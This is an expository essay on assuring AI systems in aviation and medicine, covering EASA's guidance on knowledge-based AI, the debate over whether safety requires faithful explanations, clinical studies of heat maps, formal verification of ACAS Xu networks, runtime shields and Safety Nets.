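In its 2024 concept paper, EASA observed that most aviation applicants were proposing machine learning, but that high safety standards were pushing some of them towards knowledge-based AI. EASA didn't name the applicants or compare their systems' performance, so the remark is evidence of what developers expect to get approved, not of what works better. The paper gave guidance only for machine learning, but EASA added symbolic AI in the proposed Issue 03 and invited comments on it until 12 August 2026.

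A presentation on the website of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, defines logic- and knowledge-based approaches as those that solve problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base. They include expert systems, deductive engines, and search and optimisation. According to mefby, Issue 03 separates these approaches from traditional rule-based programs, in which engineers write every rule into the code and can trace it. A knowledge-based system has a reasoning engine that can infer conclusions nobody wrote down.

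A symbolic system can reach a wrong conclusion because a fact is missing, even if every rule is correct. *Hybrid MKNF for Aeronautics Applications* (2026) combines two ways of representing aviation knowledge, one of which is logic programming. Logic programs make the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not known to be true as false. Suppose a program can recommend diverting only to airports with a fire service, and nobody has entered whether the nearest airport has one. The program will conclude that it doesn't and rule the airport out. A system that distinguished "no" from "unknown" could ask the crew to check.

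Testing the code alone would not find this fault, which helps explain why EASA also wants assurance of the knowledge. According to mefby, the proposal treats this as a counterpart to learning assurance. Developers would have to show that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative, much as they would for training data. The W-shaped process would cover the knowledge in its first V and the implementation in its second. Issue 03 also acknowledges that nobody can verify every behaviour of a reasoning system, and uses declared operating conditions to limit the uncertainty.

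The line between a knowledge base and ordinary rules is not sharp, since even TCAS's hand-written rules interact in ways that are hard to predict. The line is also unclear in EU guidance on the AI Act. Linklaters' *AI know it when AI see it* reports that the European Commission excludes systems based on predefined rules from its definition of AI, because they do not learn, reason or model. But Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) notes that the same guidelines discuss early expert systems for medical diagnosis among the techniques that count as AI. A developer could plausibly describe some programs either way, and the choice would affect how much evidence the authority asks for.

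A knowledge-based system is still much easier to trace than a neural network. Engineers can't list all its conclusions in advance, but they can follow any one of them back to the facts and rules that produced it. Binding aviation regulations for these systems will take longer. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the November 2025 proposal covers data-driven AI and leaves knowledge-based and hybrid systems to a future extension.

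Explicit logic is better established in aviation than in medicine or driving because it already handles collision avoidance, where the inputs are distances, speeds and directions. A knowledge base could plausibly replace a network for advice that combines weather, fuel and airport data, if it can answer in time on an aircraft's limited computers. Reading a runway sign or finding a runway in a camera image would still require a network, and the knowledge base could only reason about the network's output.

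## Whether a safe system needs an explanation

Reading scans and street scenes still takes a neural network, so a regulator that required a faithful explanation of every output would have to reject most of these systems. Some philosophers and doctors think that would be a mistake. Patients and passengers need systems that work, and tests can show that a system works even if nobody knows how. Engineers can also set firm limits on what some networks do without explaining how they work.

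### The case for testing instead of explaining

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors adopted both drugs because patients who took them got better. Philosophers who oppose a general requirement for explanations argue that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can explain, and that it is right to do so when there is good evidence that they help.

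They add that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Researchers had to stop a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer because more of those given the supplements developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although researchers had some reason to expect each of them to work.

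Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors rarely know that much about a disease, and their judgement about an unusual patient can be as hard to trace as a network's output. Some authors call it a "lethal prejudice" to choose a readable model over a more accurate opaque one. They argue that a hospital that does so harms patients for the sake of an explanation that may be worth little. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply to them in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

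On this view, the pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of death looks less faulty. It was right about patients who get the usual care, which for people with asthma includes intensive care. A hospital could use it to find patients who are likely to die despite the usual care. Using it to decide whom to send home would be a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that. Defenders of testing therefore want authorities to approve each system for a particular task, as they approve a drug for a particular disease. Developers would have to test it on data from varied settings, compare it with current practice in trials, and keep checking its accuracy afterwards. This is sensible, but the researchers noticed the asthma problem by reading the model.

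Ghassemi, Oakden‐Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, based on the failures of explanation methods such as saliency maps. An explanation method that is right about most scans can still be wrong about a particular one, and the doctor can't tell. They recommend rigorous testing, on the developers' own data and on outside data, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They also caution against making explainability a condition for clinical use.

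### Systems that diagnose better than doctors

The more accurate an opaque system is, the greater the loss from rejecting it. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, in which a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors. The cases included real emergency patients. For one of them, the model correctly suspected from the records that the underlying problem was lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart.

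Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a wider gap. In its system, MAI-DxO, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that doctors without reference materials got 22 per cent of them right. Specialists, who would normally handle such cases, did not take part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft and Beth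 Israel Deaconess have started a study with real patients.

If the gap is anywhere near as wide in hospitals, it would be hard to justify withholding the system from patients on the grounds that nobody can explain it. But doctors can often check a diagnosis themselves. If a system suggests lupus, they can order blood tests without knowing what led to the suggestion. A passenger has no such chance to check whether a car is right not to brake.

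Doctors could also read the agents' debate, but it contains only the reasoning the agents state, which may leave out what determined the diagnosis. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, notes that much of the improvement came from more powerful underlying models and that the panel added a further gain.

### Replies from new conditions, accidents and appeals

A drug's test results carry over to new places better than a neural network's. Aspirin relieves pain in much the same way in every hospital because patients' bodies are similar. A network's accuracy can also depend on the scanner or on printed markers, as it did for the COVID-19 classifiers. Testing at each new hospital would expose most such failures, but not those that begin when the hospital later buys another scanner. Tests also cannot cover every rare combination of conditions, and by the 3/p rule, showing that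 failures are extremely rare takes an impractical number of tests.

Models with similar accuracy can also rely on different features. McDermid and colleagues compared two networks that give advice about patients on ventilators, one 86.5 per cent accurate and the other 87.1 per cent. DeepLIFT, an attribution method, gave age, gender and ethnicity almost no importance in the first network but gave age and gender more in the second. It also gave features a clinician would consider, such as how deeply the patient was breathing, more importance in the first network. A regulator who saw only the accuracy figures might have chosen the second network for a gain of 0.6 percentage points. The attributions could be wrong, and a network that ignores gender can still discriminate through features correlated with it. McDermid and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reason for regulators to ask questions,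 not as proof that the first network is fairer.

Accident investigators need to know why a system produced a particular output, rather than how it performs on average. If a car hits a pedestrian, they need to know whether the network missed her because of her dark coat or the low sun, and whether every car with the same software has the same fault. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, a system that makes such reviews easier. For each conflict between aircraft, Mallard records how it classified the conflict, which strategy it chose from a ranked list and how it changed the flight plans. Controllers can replay this record step by step. Because Mallard follows an explicit algorithm, a log of its steps can be a faithful explanation.

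With a neural network, investigators have to do more of the analysis themselves, by rerunning the network on altered inputs. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations during the journey would help drivers, and suggest that a more powerful model may be justifiable if investigators can still analyse incidents afterwards. Accident investigation is therefore a better reason to keep the data and the exact software than to explain every output in advance.

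People who want to challenge a decision also care about a single case. A defendant with a high risk score learns little from hearing that most scores are accurate. A second assessment may settle a complaint that the score is wrong, without an explanation. But if the defendant complains that the system used race, the court needs evidence of how the system produced the score. A plausible but false explanation could defeat a justified complaint.

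Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply on more practical grounds that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret. Suppose doctors working alone are right 73 per cent of the time. If they followed a black box with 90 per cent accuracy in half of their cases, chosen at random, they would be right about 82 per cent of the time. They would do better with an interpretable model that had 85 per cent accuracy if they always followed it. But this argument depends on how doctors actually behave, and explanations can also persuade them to follow bad advice.

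### What explanations do for users

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. They recruited 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged the causes of sudden breathing failure from patients' symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. Each participant was meant to see two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half of the participants also saw heat maps that explained the predictions.

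The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heat map. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses in both trials.

| Trial | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
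| Breathing failure, ordinary model | 73.0 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Breathing failure, biased model | 73.0 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Brain scans | 82.5 | 87.7 | 88.5 |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true effect of the heat maps could plausibly be anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat, but they didn't undo the harm. The extra accuracy from heat maps in the brain-scan trial was not significant either.

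The heat maps for the biased model seem to have been roughly faithful. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers trained one model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. This is only indirect evidence that the maps were faithful. Although they showed the fault, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Each clinician saw only a few such cases. An engineer who looked at hundreds of the maps would have had a better chance of noticing that the model was using the bones.

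Most other trials measure only how well people perform, not whether the explanations are faithful, and their results are mixed. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, and the explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. With only eight clinicians, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. By contrast, in the study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, radiologists who used heat maps were 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

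Reviews of the research suggest why the results vary. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on the AI when its explanations were very reassuring or time was short. In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, clinicians' existing attitudes to AI and the correctness of its advice had more consistent effects than explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that no single kind of support works for every task, and that showing the probability of each possible answer may sometimes work better than an explanation. Much of the evidence is also weak. The review of medical imaging rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

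Air traffic controllers were better at finding a fault. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), they commented aloud while watching two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, control simulated traffic. A display showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant. Hawk had included an aircraft that another was catching up with at only 12 knots, so the controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious. If Hawk made its plans from the aircraft on the display, the explanation was faithful for that step. The controllers were probably also helped by working with aircraft and closing speeds every day, whereas few doctors are used to interpreting coloured patches on an X-ray. The sessions only gathered comments, so it is unknown whether the display would make air traffic safer.

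### Proofs about small networks

Engineers can prove that a network will always behave in a certain way without understanding why it does. Take the small network from earlier that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. Its neurons compute max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a) and a + b, and its output is half their total. Suppose the requirement is that the output must never be less than a. Nobody could test every pair of numbers, but there are only two cases to check:

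1. If a is at least as large as b, the second neuron outputs 0. The total is (a − b) + (a + b) = 2a, so the output is a.
2. If b is larger, the first neuron outputs 0. The total is (b − a) + (a + b) = 2b, so the output is b, which is more than a.

The requirement therefore holds for every input. This method works because a neuron of this kind is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs a weighted sum. Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to weighted sums, which a computer can check easily.

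An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of on and off. Reluplex, a program that Guy Katz and others published in 2017, avoids checking every combination by splitting a neuron into two cases only when it has to. According to Christensen and colleagues, it was the first solver of its type designed for deep neural networks, and its developers used it to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. A property might be that the network never advises a left turn when another aircraft is close by on the left.

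A proof covers every input that meets its conditions, so the 3/p rule doesn't apply. But the computing time can grow exponentially with the network's size. Levy and Perl put the limit at a few thousand neurons, and a proof also requires access to all the weights. Christensen and colleagues cite a later comparison of verification tools for collision avoidance, in which no tool both gave complete answers and could handle large networks.

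Without a definition of "pedestrian" in pixels, engineers can't state the property they want to prove about a camera system, so faster computers wouldn't solve the problem. Even for ACAS Xu, a network could satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in a situation none of them covers.

### Shields

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and check each action before the system carries it out. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging a model to follow a rule from enforcing the rule. Penalties during training encourage compliance, but the model may still break the rule later. A shield enforces the rule with separate code that blocks or changes any action that would break it.

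Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour, and there is an obstacle 30 metres ahead. If the car can slow down by 7 metres per second every second, it needs 14² ÷ (2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop. The shield's rule is that the car must always have room to stop. Once a second, the network proposes an action:

1. The network proposes to keep going. After another second the obstacle would be 16 metres away, which is more than 14, so the shield allows it.
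2. A second later, the network again proposes to keep going. That would leave only 2 metres, so the shield blocks the action and applies the brakes.
3. The car stops after 14 metres, with 2 metres to spare.

The shield works regardless of why the network's output was to keep going. Its own decision also has a faithful explanation, which is that the car would no longer have had room to stop.

Marra and colleagues point out that such a guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. On a wet road, the car might slow by only 4 metres per second each second and need 24.5 metres to stop. A shield that assumed a dry road would still start braking only when the obstacle was 16 metres away, and the car would hit it at about 30 kilometres per hour. If the shield gets its distances from a neural network that doesn't detect the obstacle, the shield won't brake at all.

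A shield can only prevent what its rule forbids. A hospital could block any insulin dose above a fixed maximum, for example, but a dose below that maximum can still be far too high for a particular patient. A stricter limit would catch more of these errors, but it would also block doses that some patients need.

### Safety Nets

If engineers have a table of the right output for every situation, they can correct all of a network's errors in advance. This is the idea behind a Safety Net. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center described Safety Nets for two simplified versions of ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

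The version for turns has 40 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left. Each network takes three inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and its relative heading. The table for each network covers 32 distances, 41 directions and 41 headings, or 53,792 situations. The engineers build and use the Safety Net as follows:

1. They train the network on every situation in the table. They hold none back for testing, because they want the network to memorise the table, not to generalise from it.
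2. They run the trained network on every situation and compare its advice with the table.
3. Wherever the two differ, they store the situation and the right advice in a list of corrections.
4. In flight, the software rounds the actual situation to the nearest one in the table. If that situation is on the list, the software gives the stored advice. Otherwise it runs the network.

The networks for turns reproduced 99.65 per cent of the table on average, leaving about 190 corrections per network. The version for climbs and descents has nine networks, each covering about 4 million situations. They reproduced 97.77 per cent, leaving about 800,000 corrections in total. With the corrections, both systems give the right output at every grid point. An answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the aircraft needs only about one per second.

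The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the network, so nobody has to explain the network to establish it. If the network got everything wrong, the list would contain the whole table, and the output would still be right. Christensen and colleagues argue that the full comparison satisfies several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives, including the one that requires a bound on errors with new data, because no situation on the grid is new.

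The network's only purpose is to save memory, and it doesn't save any in these small examples. Christensen and colleagues compare their Safety Nets, which take up about 5 megabytes for turns and 223 for climbs and descents, with the 4 gigabytes or more that they give for a table-based ACAS X. But their simplified tables are much smaller than the full ones. The tables for turns contain about 2.2 million situations, so a plain list of the right advice, at one byte per situation, would take up about 2 megabytes. The same calculation gives about 36 megabytes for climbs and descents, although they estimate that more efficient storage could shrink that Safety Net to about 20. The approach may be more useful at full scale, where they estimate that each part of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion situations.

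### Between the grid points

An aircraft in flight is almost never exactly at a grid point. With 41 evenly spaced directions, the points are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 12,000 feet, a 4.5-degree shift moves its assumed position sideways by more than 900 feet.

The original table-based systems interpolate, which means that they blend the scores of neighbouring points. Suppose the table contains these scores, where the higher score wins:

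| Direction of the other aircraft | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 10 | 8 |
| 9 degrees | 2 | 9 |

At 4 degrees, interpolation gives about 6.4 for left and 8.4 for right, so the original system would advise a right turn. The Safety Net agrees with the table at both grid points, but it would round 4 degrees down to 0 and advise a left turn. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the grid points, and leave the space between them to future work.

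An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, did cover this space. Its developers divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes and used verification software, including Reluplex, to check whether the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box. They added any box they couldn't confirm to the stored list. This guarantee is stronger, but they established it only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time left.

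Both designs need a complete specification, because engineers can find and correct every error only if they know the right output for every input. No doctor could say which of all possible X-rays show tumours, because even at 224 × 224 pixels with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 120,000 digits.

Even a complete specification can be wrong. The table comes from a model of how aircraft move, and Christensen and colleagues assume that every aircraft broadcasts its position. If the model leaves out something that happens in real encounters, the Safety Net will exactly reproduce any bad advice that results in the table.

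### Which safety claims need a faithful explanation

Engineers don't need an explanation to support a claim about what a system does if they have another way to check the claim. They can compare a Safety Net with its table to show that its advice is right at every grid point. They can use a shield and reliable measurements to show that a car always has room to stop. A hospital can run a trial to show that a classifier finds 95 per cent of tumours in patients like its own. A faithful explanation would add little to any of these claims and couldn't replace the evidence for them.

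A claim about why a system gives its outputs can require a faithful explanation. Suppose a developer claims that a classifier responds to tumours and not to something that often accompanies them, such as a marker on the image. Engineers can cover the marker to test whether the classifier relies on it, but to rule out clues that nobody has thought of, they need a faithful explanation of what the network uses. They also need one to claim that retraining has removed the cause of an accident, and not just changed the output for similar scenes. Assuring a defendant that race played no part in a risk score, directly or through other features, requires one too.

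A proof can support a safety claim about untested conditions if engineers can describe those conditions exactly, as they can for ACAS Xu. They can't describe X-rays or street scenes that way, so the claim that a network will work with a new scanner or at an unusual junction depends on whether the clues it uses are still reliable there. A faithful explanation could identify those clues, but engineers would still have to check their reliability in the new conditions.

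Without such an explanation, an authority can still approve a system under narrower conditions. It could allow a classifier only on the types of scanner used in its trials, require a doctor to read every scan as well, and withdraw approval if accuracy falls. Medical regulators treat drugs with unknown mechanisms in much the same way. This approach is reasonable when failures harm one patient at a time and doctors can detect them early enough to respond, but much less so for a level A aircraft system, where the first failure could kill everyone on board.
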